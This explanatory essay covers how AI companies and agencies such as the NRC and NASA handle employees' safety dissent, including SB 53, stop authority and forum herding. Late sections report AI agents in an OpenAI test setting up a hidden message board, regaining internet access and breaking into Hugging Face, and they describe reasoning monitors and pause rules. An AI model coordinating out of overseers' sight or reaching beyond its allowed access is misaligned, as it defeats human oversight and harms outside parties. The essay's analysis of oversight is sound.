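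Many replies count as public answers but are still useless. A leader may answer a slightly different question, or read out a statement that the communications team wrote before anyone had asked anything. A leader may also give a good answer and promise a second test, then let the promise lapse once attention has moved on. A simple check is whether an expert who heard the reply could name a fact that would show it to be wrong. "We take testing very seriously" fails this check because nothing in the logs could show it to be false. "We ran it on a second machine and all 400 logs were complete" passes because a colleague with access to the logs can verify it.

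### The warnings about Bard

Google's launch of the chatbot Bard in 2023 involved a widely read post, a formal risk review and questions to leaders at a company meeting. Most of what the public knows comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which Insurance Journal republished as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The investigation drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

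OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December Google's senior leaders had declared a "code red". That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored its products' readiness in several categories. Gennai said products would still need to score 100% on child safety but might launch with 80 or 85% on fairness, the company's term for reducing bias.

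In February 2023 a Google employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. When Google asked staff to test Bard shortly before the launch, one reported that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Another found that its scuba-diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death.

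Staff also questioned their leaders at a company-wide meeting on 2 March. Mollman (2023), in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, reported the exchange from audio that CNBC had obtained. One employee used Dory, Google's internal question forum, to point out that systems like Bard are "not good at ensuring their text is fact-based", and asked why the first big use of such a system should be search, which is about finding true information.

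Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied, "I just want to be very clear: Bard is not search." He called it a collaborative service and a creative companion, but added, "We can't stop users from trying to use it like search." His first sentence recategorized the product without addressing its accuracy. His later admission showed listeners that the problem remained, since people who used Bard like search would meet the same errors whatever Google called it. If he had replied privately, only the questioner could have noticed this.

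The other answers were less useful to staff. When an employee asked about Bard's factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope in its first public demonstration, Krawczyk stressed that Bard had not launched yet and was still in testing. Another employee called the launch "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said he disagreed with the premise and that Google had worked on AI for a long time. That was true, but it did not rule out a rushed launch.

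Later accounts of the formal review differ. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March, Gennai overruled members of her team who had written in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said she added risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business. They approved a limited, experimental launch with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards and called it an experiment.

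If Gennai's account is right, the review achieved more than the post because it went to people who could decide, and they attached conditions to the launch. The post reached nearly 7,000 people, none of whom had to act on it, and Bloomberg mentions no reply from a leader. Leaders could have posted a short public reply explaining what the review had found, which risks they accepted and why. Some readers might still have disagreed, but they would have known that someone had considered the problem.

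The post was also poor evidence because a decision-maker cannot check a claim like "worse than useless", whereas anyone can ask Bard how to land a plane and read the answer. The readers who complained about wrong facts had a good point, as the failed public demonstration had shown. It was harder to judge whether the errors were dangerous enough to stop an experimental launch. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

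Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that apply its principles. Employees who worked on ethics said speaking up had become futile. The company had also restricted mailing lists and internal channels where people used to voice doubts openly, through guidelines meant to reduce toxicity. Several employees saw the guidelines as a way of policing speech.

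### When the company picks the questions

In January 2025, Meta changed how its staff could question leaders. Employees had previously been able to submit questions publicly, according to 9to5Mac's *Meta memo threatening to fire leakers is immediately leaked*. At a company-wide meeting on 30 January, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complained that everything he said leaked. Under the new arrangement, described in 404 Media's *Zuckerberg Says 'Everything I Say Leaks' in Leaked Meeting Audio*, staff voted on questions in advance and Zuckerberg addressed their "main themes" instead of taking the questions directly.

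The Verge, quoted by RetailWire, reported that for the first time not everyone at Meta could see the ranking of the most popular questions. Meta also turned off comments on the livestream, according to The Independent. Entrepreneur's *'There Are Repercussions'* reports that Meta's human resources department had warned staff it would skip questions that "might be unproductive if they leak".

Much of that meeting concerned layoffs and company policy rather than technical risk. Meta had a reasonable motive for changing the format, since executives give blander answers when they expect to read them in the press. But the new format resembles the confidential survey of the 60 engineers, because the organisers could learn which questions were popular while the staff who voted could not see how many colleagues wanted the same answer. A company that must leave a question out can still show its wording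 and vote count and mark it as unanswered, so that staff know what their leaders declined to discuss.

### Public counts and anonymous reports in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such research. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day. Korbak and colleagues wrote that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

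John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The companies are in much the same position as the 60 engineers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that insiders increasingly agree that a slowdown may become necessary, but that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. When people from several competitors sign the same list, each company at least learns that people at the others share the worry.

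The 394 signatures are weaker evidence of willingness to defy OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed, so employees had reason to think signing was safe. The chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. But Axios' *1,200 AI workers call for a slowdown* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The petition also asks for the ability to slow down, a much milder request than asking the company to halt a particular release.

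OpenAI's leaders answered in public. Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". OpenAI also said in a statement that the world may need to pace AI's advance "at some point in the future", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Those words commit OpenAI to the idea of pacing, but they would be hard to use against a decision to carry on because employees can't tell from them whether that point has arrived.

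Axios reported that by November many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models (Mills 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). The article cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees told Axios they feared that executives would put profits before safety.

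Both companies replied through spokespeople. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's staff could check whether that delay happened, though they would have to know which model the company meant.

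A report like this can weaken pluralistic ignorance, because an engineer who thought she was alone learns that others share her fear. But she doesn't learn how many do. Two dozen sources could represent a widespread view or a small group, and some of them may not be employees. The article also groups together views that would lead to different decisions. To find out how many employees hold each view, a company could run an anonymous poll with separate questions about releasing a named model, using it internally and training its successor, and show everyone the results.

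### How much a head count proves

A sceptical manager might reply that safety is a technical matter, and that 60 worried people cannot make a sound test faulty. He is largely right about the evidence. Suppose 65% of engineers would have doubts about an unsafe release, and 55% would have doubts about a safe one because releases make engineers nervous. Sixty doubters out of 100 is then almost equally likely in either case:

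(0.65 ÷ 0.55)⁶⁰ × (0.35 ÷ 0.45)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.97

This figure is the factor by which the count changes the odds that the release is unsafe. A factor of 0.97 leaves the odds almost unchanged, even if each engineer formed her opinion independently. The count is more informative if the company has asked the same question before. If about 20 engineers had doubts before each of the last ten releases and 60 have doubts now, the managers should find out what changed.

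The 60 may also have got their doubts from the same frightening post, which would make them no more independent than four teams reading one log. A good poll would therefore ask people whether they have seen a problem themselves and, if so, what it was.

Even so, the count helps leaders decide what to explain. If 60 of the 100 people who know the system best remain unconvinced, either the leaders have not given their reasons or the reasons are not very good. Leaders can find out which by explaining their reasons publicly. A large count may also bring out evidence, because someone who has kept an odd log to herself for a week may post it once she learns that 59 colleagues share her worry. But she might just as easily leave the reporting to one of them.

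A small count can instead discourage people from speaking up. Suppose the poll finds that only 5 of the 100 engineers have doubts, half as many as each doubter had guessed, and one of the five has found the answer key on the test machine. She may decide that so many colleagues can't be wrong and keep the discovery to herself. To reduce this risk, the company could collect people's reasons before it shows them the total, and have the head of testing reply to each reason regardless of how many people gave it. If the answer key was on that machine, the test is unsound even if the other 99 engineers voted to go ahead.

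## Taking a doubt through a formal route

Suppose the engineer learns from her thread that the machine was almost idle on Tuesday afternoon, so heavy load can't explain the three incomplete logs. Someone has since wiped the machine, so nobody can check whether the answer key was on it. The head of testing has read the thread and still trusts the result. With six days left before the release, more replies are unlikely to help the engineer. She needs a decision from someone who isn't already committed to the result.

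A formal route should get an employee an answer to her concern in six steps. Someone receives the concern, and someone sorts it by urgency. A reviewer who had no part in the original decision examines it, a person with authority decides, and that person replies in writing. If the reply doesn't convince her, she can appeal. AI developers' published policies give little detail on several of these steps, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, has spelled out all six.

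### The six steps at a nuclear regulator

The procedure in NRC (2023) applies to a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO), a written disagreement with a position the agency has already adopted. A separate "non-concurrence" process covers positions still in draft.

The main choice at intake is how much to require of the person who files, and the NRC requires a lot. On a standard form, she describes the position she disagrees with, her own view, the alternatives she proposes and what could happen if the agency ignored her. She rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. She also says whom she has already talked to, because the agency expects people to try informal discussion first unless something prevents it.

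All this saves the reviewers time. But a demanding form also discourages people who have little evidence, as is often the case when someone first doubts that something new is safe. The engineer could easily write that three logs are incomplete and nobody knows why, but she would struggle to describe the consequences.

The NRC does not accept anonymous DPOs. Someone who wants to hide her name can give an unsigned one to a manager who agrees to act as her surrogate and relay the reviewers' questions and her answers. The NRC warns that this may not protect her identity, and it would not help the engineer, who has already posted her three runs under her own name. People may fear reprisal even where the rules forbid it. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 say the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders, while a research leader there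 wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

A programme manager then screens the DPO, normally within ten business days. The NRC sends allegations of misconduct elsewhere and rejects issues it has already considered unless there is significant new information. If it rejects a DPO, it tells the person who submitted it why and what other options they have.

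A company must choose whose judgement to rely on when deciding how urgent a concern is. The person who files it knows the problem but may exaggerate it. A screener has the experience of many cases but may not understand this one. The NRC starts from the submitter's own ratings and can ask for a second opinion from a list of in-house experts called the Tiger Team. If the danger looks immediate, senior officials can act without waiting for a review.

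Screeners are most likely to misjudge a concern when the danger is unfamiliar. A screener can rank a report of a cracked pipe because she knows what cracked pipes do, but in May 2026 a report of an AI agent leaving notes for other agents might have seemed merely odd. These mistakes are hard to discover because few people revisit concerns marked as minor.

Before appointing reviewers, the programme manager may bring the submitter and the decision-maker together to try to settle the matter. If they agree on what to do, the submitter withdraws the DPO. This can save everyone months of work, but a junior employee meeting with a senior official may settle for less than she should.

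It is also hard to find a reviewer who is independent of the decision and understands it. The people who know most about the file-reading test are the ones who built it and vouched for it. The NRC normally appoints a panel of three, one of them from a list the submitter can supply. No member should have authority over the submitter, and the chair normally comes from another office. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. It can also consult outside experts, such as those at the national laboratories.

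The panel first writes a short summary of the issues and asks the submitter to agree to it, so that it doesn't spend months reviewing the wrong issue. The summary also limits what the panel can examine. If the engineer filed a concern about missing log lines and the panel found that every model could read the answer key, under the NRC's rules the panel would normally have to raise that discovery separately.

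The panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision. The head has the authority to change the document, whereas an outsider without that authority might recommend a change that is never made. But the head also has an interest in having been right the first time, and the arrangement fails if the head rejects good advice to protect the office. The submitter has some defence against this because she also receives the panel's report and can see where the decision departs from it.

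The office head must reply with a memo that gives the decision, the reasons and any follow-up work, in enough detail for an independent reader to understand. The memo can still be vague or answer a weaker version of the concern, but the submitter can check for this by comparing it point by point with the summary she agreed to. Follow-up work can also lapse, so the NRC requires completion dates and tells her about delays.

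An employee who is still unconvinced has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, for some offices, to the commissioners who run the agency. She should point to technical flaws in the decision, and the office head responds in writing. The result of the appeal is final, and she must carry out any work it assigns her even if she disagrees. The possibility of an appeal gives the office head a reason to reply carefully in the first place. But an appeal is worth little if the person who hears it has already backed the disputed decision, which could easily happen at a company whose chief executive has announced the release date.

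The NRC's 2023 targets for these steps were as follows.

| Step | Business days |
|---|---|
| Screening | 10 |
| Attempt to settle informally | 10 |
| Appointing the panel | 10 |
| Panel's report | 75 |
| Decision | 30 |
| **Total to a first decision** | **135** |
| Time allowed for filing an appeal | 15 |
| Appeal | 77 |

A case that used all this time would take 227 business days, or about 45 weeks.

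### Complaints about the NRC's process

A review can be thorough and still finish too late to matter. At the Palo Verde nuclear plant, one of the two emergency diesel generators for the Unit 3 reactor exploded during a test run. The licence allowed the reactor to run for up to ten days with only one working generator. The owner asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to extend this to 21 days and then to 62, and the NRC agreed. One or more NRC staff members filed differing professional opinions (DPOs) against the approval, according to *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), a post on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. Its subtitle, "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong", suggests that Lochbaum was critical of how the agency handled the DPOs.

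On the 2023 timetable, a first decision in such a dispute would take 27 weeks, and a 62-day permission would have run out long before then. The decision could not affect how the agency handled this broken generator, though it might improve how the agency handles the next one.

Staff have had other complaints. In June 2018, the NRC completed a study of reprisal and people's reluctance to raise concerns. In a 2019 review, it collected concerns and suggestions about its processes for differing views, and drafted recommendations to "eliminate, or significantly reduce" the most important and most common concerns. Some of the results appear in the 2023 rules, which introduced the attempt at informal settlement, the Tiger Team and a meeting at the start of each appeal.

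The delays remained a problem. In June 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) held a workshop on the NRC's culture for former commissioners, senior leaders and staff, partly on improving the DPO process. Congress had also told the agency to keep a differing opinion's effect on schedules in proportion to its importance for safety.

In March 2026 the agency cut its target for a DPO from 135 business days to 11 to 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences, which had taken 59 business days, should now take 11 to 15. A new screening tool ranks each case by its importance for safety, and staff working on a case put their other duties aside until they finish. Mike King, the executive director for operations, admitted the agency had been slow and said many of the disputes were "not all that safety significant". He said the changes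 would not make reviews less thorough.

The early results are good but limited. In two trials, the agency finished non-concurrences in an average of 7.5 business days. That pace may be harder to keep for a DPO that needs outside experts, and King's assurance about thoroughness will be hard to judge until the agency has handled several such cases. The screening tool could also worsen the existing weakness in sorting, since an unfamiliar danger ranked low will now get less of everyone's time.

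Letting staff put other work aside seems the most useful of the changes. Staff use the two processes at most about ten times a year, out of thousands of decisions. If each case took three reviewers three full weeks, ten cases would take 450 working days, roughly a year's work for two employees. Delaying a licence can cost far more than that, so it makes sense to let a few people work only on the case until they finish.

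The engineer's company hasn't made its final decision on the release, so her case would be a non-concurrence at the NRC. Even at the pace of the two trials, the reviewers would probably finish after the release. A company that ships a new model every few weeks needs either a much faster review or someone who can hold the release during the review.

### NASA's separate chain of engineers

NASA keeps reviewers independent through a second line of authority, separate from the managers who run each project. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, the accident investigators recommended an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost and with funding directly from headquarters. NASA eventually adopted a version in which engineers and safety staff work on a project but have their own funding and reporting lines.

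*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains NASA's technical authority system to staff at the Goddard Space Flight Center. A technical authority is a person to whom the Administrator, the head of NASA, has formally delegated responsibility for independent oversight. Separate authorities cover engineering, safety and health. They set and enforce technical standards and take formal dissents through the agency.

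NASA defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against the agency's interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly. Anyone can raise one, regardless of seniority. The dissenter first notifies the technical authority, and both sides agree on what the dispute is about. Each side then describes the risks and effects of the decision as it sees them. They identify the specific points on which they differ, and a manager decides. A dissenter who still disagrees can take the issue to the next level.

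At Goddard, an engineering dissent can pass through eight levels. It starts with the project's lead systems engineer, then goes to a branch head, a division chief, the engineering director and the centre's director. From there it can go to NASA's chief engineer, the associate administrator and the Administrator. The centre's director can use a faster path to headquarters. The Goddard guidance sets no number of days for any level and calls only for a "timely review and decision".

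Hyde and colleagues also tell technical authorities to act before anyone files, by looking for people who may disagree with a decision and helping to settle the matter. They should also warn the project manager of a possible dissent and explain the reasons for it. At the NRC, the submitter has to start the process herself. At a company with NASA's system, a technical authority who read the thread about the three runs would be expected to approach the engineer.

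The separation is incomplete. The lead systems engineer, who is often the first to hear a dissent, works on the project and may have helped make the decision. At the top, the Administrator is responsible for both safety and the success of NASA's programmes. Someone has to weigh the two eventually, so complete separation probably isn't possible. The second chain still includes several people who can support a dissent without putting their own schedule at risk.

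NASA has had trouble getting people to use the process. Hyde and colleagues use the term "churn" for a technical dispute that drags on and distracts the project. In the most common form, managers have accepted a risk and some engineers still strongly disagree, but nobody files a formal dissent that would force a resolution. Churn can also arise when someone threatens to file a dissent, or when a dissenter loses and keeps arguing.

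One likely reason is that NASA expects a dissenter to bring a well-supported argument based on data. An engineer with a bad feeling and three odd logs may decide that she doesn't have enough evidence, and keep complaining to colleagues at lunch instead. A company could reduce this problem by letting people file questions as well as arguments. She could reasonably ask a technical authority, "Why are these logs incomplete, and does it matter?", and he may have the access to find out.

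NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), a decision memo, records the choice by the agency's leaders to improve the process for dissenting opinions, as NASA then called them, but leave the funding arrangements unchanged. In February 2026, NASA published its findings on the crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner, which had kept two astronauts in space months longer than planned. The findings identified "critical vulnerabilities" in the spacecraft's propulsion, NASA's oversight model and the culture of commercial human spaceflight, as Wattles reported for CNN. By then, NASA had had a written dissent procedure for years, but it was not enough to prevent those problems.

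### What California requires

Congress can tell public agencies such as the NRC and NASA to change their procedures. A private company can write a good procedure and later weaken it. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required some AI developers to have parts of such a procedure.

The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions on 26 January 2026, though others may have met them since.

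A large frontier developer must have an internal channel through which certain employees can anonymously report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act's transparency rules. It must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary of the reports and its responses. The Act also bans retaliation against employees whose reports meet its conditions.

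These rules secure the first of the six steps and keep the reporter informed afterwards. They also make it harder for executives to keep a serious warning from the board. But the company still chooses the reviewer, and the monthly deadline is for an update, not a decision. A company could satisfy that rule by writing "we are still looking into it" every month for half a year. The engineer might not receive even the first update until weeks after the release.

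Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. LawAI worries that this threshold will discourage people from reporting, because nobody can calculate the death toll of a new kind of failure in advance.

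Only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The Act defines them as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases where a model deceives its developer.

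It is unclear how many people the definition covers, and a court may have to decide. LawAI points out that a broad reading could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks.

Supporters of the limit argue that these employees are best placed to judge such risks, so their reports will be better informed. Critics reply that other people also have important information. The infrastructure colleague who knows about the logger might not be covered, although her evidence could determine whether a safety test is valid. Contractors are not covered, even though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

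The critics have the better case here. A company worried about poorly informed reports can sort them after they arrive, as the NRC does, without leaving the people who make them unprotected. The Act does protect any employee who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself, and LawAI thinks all employees can most likely use the anonymous channel for such reports.

The engineer works on safety tests, so she is probably covered, but three odd runs fall far short of evidence of 50 deaths. She could use the channel if she believed in good faith that they pointed to a catastrophic risk, but she would be protected from retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause to believe" it. LawAI notes that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under the Act if the company punished her. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is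 negligible for a company of this size, although she could also sue for damages.

### How the companies' policies compare

OpenAI's policy covers far more kinds of concern than SB 53 does, but its review is weaker than the NRC's. An NRC panel examines the technical question and reaches its own conclusion, whereas OpenAI's Compliance team checks whether the right people are deciding with enough information. In the engineer's case, Compliance might find that the head of testing is the right person to decide and has read the thread, then close the review without anyone else having judged whether the test is sound.

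SB 53 partly makes up for the policy's lack of a deadline for safety concerns. If a covered employee reports a catastrophic risk through the channel the Act requires, the company must now update her every month.

Anthropic's published route gives the reporter more control over who hears the concern, since she can bypass the officer who approves decisions under the company's scaling policy. But it covers only suspected breaches of that policy. An engineer who believes the company followed the policy but the policy itself misses a danger would have to raise the concern elsewhere.

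Google DeepMind had not published its full whistleblowing policy when the AI Whistleblower Initiative checked in 2025, so there is much less to compare. Its staff may have an excellent procedure, but outsiders, including people deciding whether to take a job there, can't check it.

### Two emails to OpenAI's executives

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during safety tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times report carried by the Indian newspaper Business Standard. The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

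OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had always been committed to AI safety, took every report and concern seriously and had dedicated channels for raising them. He also said that it needed to improve its safety work faster and had slowed some of its research. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, includes this reply and adds that two employees described months of repeated concerns about security in testing, which the company either disregarded or acted on very slowly.

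The existence of dedicated channels doesn't answer the complaint, because the two employees had used email. Their email reached executives with the power to decide, but no procedure obliged those executives to examine the monitoring or ask anyone independent to do so. The executives also wanted the models out on time. Their reply, as the employees describe it, was about the schedule, so the employees couldn't tell from it whether the executives thought the monitoring was good enough or had decided to accept the risk. The employees had no agreed summary of the issue to compare the reply with, and no obvious place to appeal.

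Under a procedure like the NRC's, the employees would have written down which tests lacked monitoring and what could go wrong. Someone outside the release team would have examined their claim. An executive could still have gone ahead, but would have had to give reasons in writing. A reply such as "We accept this risk because the agents cannot reach the internet" would have been more useful than one about the schedule, because a colleague might have known that the agents could reach it.

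OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in. The company estimates that the current version of these monitors would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The two employees had identified the right weakness, though it is unclear whether they had asked for this kind of monitoring in particular.

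A formal channel can also do worse than a personal message. In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that researches security and privacy, used OpenAI's programme for outside researchers to report a flaw that could expose users' private chats. Patrick Wardle, the foundation's analyst, said the report sat there for a long time. According to 杨, it reached the right engineers only after Wardle contacted people he knew at the company, including its head of information security. A new employee may not have such contacts. If nobody has acknowledged a report within a few days, it is sensible to send a short message to someone who can find out what happened to it.

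Executives sometimes act on internal warnings. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns its own researchers had raised. An email may be enough for leaders who are willing to listen, but a formal route matters most when they would prefer not to hear the concern or are too busy to look into it.

### Who can stop a run

A formal review takes days at best, while a group of AI agents can do a lot of damage in an hour. A company therefore also needs stop authority, the power of a named person to halt a training run, test or release immediately. That person doesn't have to settle the technical question first, because the pause gives other people time to do so.

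In August 2026, OpenAI announced clearer rules on when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe automated alerts, it expects the staff on duty to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the new monitoring tools should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, so a pause could come up to an hour after the first detection. OpenAI wants severe problems to eventually trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

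Under OpenAI's rule, the run stops unless someone can show that it is safe to continue, whereas a dissenter at NASA must bring a well-supported argument before anyone changes a decision. The rule would probably have made a difference on 27 June, when the on-call staff traced an alert to the agents' message board and let the test continue. The alert was not a false positive, because the agents were using the board. If OpenAI had classed it as severe, the new rule would have called for a pause, however harmless the board seemed.

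Such a rule has drawbacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that a run needs. Some pauses will also be unnecessary. Suppose one severe alert in 20 is real, the staff can't rule out any of the others in time, and each pause lasts six hours. The company would lose 114 hours, almost five days, to false alarms for every real problem it caught. That is a lot, but it is less than the two weeks for which OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 to tighten its security.

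The 30-minute limit could tempt people to call an alert false to keep an important run going, so a company could require a second person, with no stake in the run, to confirm that the alert is false. The limit is also triggered by an automated alert, and an employee who notices something strange has no equivalent way to trigger it unless the company lets her page the same people that the monitoring system does. They could then ask her a few questions and decide whether to treat her message as a severe alert.

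OpenAI's post does not name the people who can stop a run or approve a restart, and the restart may be the harder decision. After the outage of early July, the security team removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then resumed the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. By 8 July the agents had made a new board and regained access to the internet, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face.

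Whoever approves a restart should therefore be able to explain what went wrong, or at least why it won't happen again. If someone with stop authority holds the release because of the engineer's three runs, he should say at the same time what would lift the hold. He might ask for 400 complete logs from a second machine and proof that the answer key was never on it. If he sets no condition, the pressure to release will grow each day, and someone may lift the hold only because it has gone on too long.

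## Keeping noise and posturing from burying warnings

The engineer's post about her three odd runs competes for attention with everything else her colleagues write about safety. They share papers, argue about policy, complain that the tests are slow and congratulate each other on launches. A serious warning may go unanswered even though the whole company can read it, because nobody has time to follow up every post.

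### Eight warnings among 107 flags

Suppose the forum receives 1,000 posts about safety in a month, and 10 of them describe a serious problem. Readers can flag any post for the testing team to check. If they flag 80% of the serious posts and only 10% of the other 990, the team receives 8 serious posts mixed in with 99 others.

If each post takes half an hour to check, the team needs about 54 hours a month. A team with only 14 hours can check 28 posts, and if it picks them at random, it will find about two of the eight real warnings. It may do worse over time, because people who find nothing wrong in nine out of ten posts may stop looking carefully.

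Now suppose the company asks anyone posting a warning to include a checkable observation, such as a run number or steps that others can repeat. Readers can then tell more easily which posts to ignore, and they flag only 2% of the posts that aren't serious. The team receives about 28 flagged posts, including the same 8 serious ones, and can check them all in 14 hours.

The company could also have three people read each post separately and send it to the team if at least two of them flag it. This would help even without the checkable observation.

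| What sends a post to the team | Serious posts sent | Other posts sent | Share that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader's flag | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| One reader's flag, after asking for an observation | 8 | about 20 | 29% |
| Flags from two of three independent readers | about 9 | about 28 | 24% |
| Flags from two of three, after asking for an observation | about 9 | about 1 | 88% |

The last row is too optimistic. Having three readers triples the work. Colleagues with similar training also make similar mistakes, so an unfamiliar danger might look trivial to all of them.

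Asking for an observation probably also loses some serious warnings. An engineer may realise that nobody has tested what happens when two agents share a machine, but she can't link to a log of a test that nobody ran. Someone else may have a worrying log that he isn't allowed to post. A warning about a planned feature is usually an argument about what could happen, because there is nothing to observe yet.

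If 3 of the 10 serious posts are like this and readers stop flagging them, the team will receive five or six serious warnings instead of eight. That is still more than the two it would have found in 14 hours without the filter. The company can do better by accepting a precise question or argument in place of an observation, and by using the request to decide what to check first rather than who may post.

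### Early votes shape later ones

Two readers are better than one only if they judge separately. On most forums, people can see others' votes before casting their own. This can lead to herding, in which people follow others' choices instead of their own information.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, measured herding on a news site where users vote comments up or down. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. As soon as a user posted a comment, the researchers randomly gave it a fake up-vote, a fake down-vote or no vote. According to a press report reprinted by Observatório da Imprensa, they cast 4,049 fake up-votes and 1,942 fake down-votes, which left the great majority of comments as a control group.

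A fake up-vote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to vote it up, and raised the comment's final score by an average of 25% compared with the controls. Since the researchers assigned the fake votes at random, the quality of the comments can't explain the difference.

In the social influence bias experiment, fake down-votes had no clear effect on final scores. Taylor explains in a blog post, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that some readers corrected the down-vote while others joined in, and the two reactions cancelled out. A later experiment on Reddit, *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), found that a single random down-vote lowered the average score of a post. Whether a warning recovers from an early down-vote might therefore depend on the forum.

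The 2013 result is somewhat encouraging for technical forums, because up-votes produced herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about IT or economics. The reason is unknown, but readers may rely less on the crowd when a claim is easier to check. If so, a post about a log would be less prone to herding than a post about whether the company is reckless.

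*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* includes an estimate that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would have about a dozen voters. If the forum sorts posts by score, the first few voters would largely determine what everyone else sees.

### When other people's answers help

People also influence each other when they estimate numbers, such as how many of a test's 400 runs are unreliable. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions on subjects such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border and the number of murders in Switzerland. The students worked in 12 groups of 12, each in a separate cubicle, and answered every question five times. Between attempts they saw the group's average answer, each member's answer,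 or nothing, depending on the question. The researchers paid them only for accuracy, so they gained nothing by agreeing.

When students could see others' answers, their estimates moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, or outside it.

Engineers who compare notes before giving their estimates can mislead a manager. Suppose 7 runs are unreliable, and two engineers separately guess 2 and 10. The average is 6, which is off by only one, and the manager can see from the range that 7 is quite possible. If the engineers compare notes and both settle on 6, each is closer to the truth and the average is still 6. But the manager now hears the same number twice and may conclude that it is reliable.

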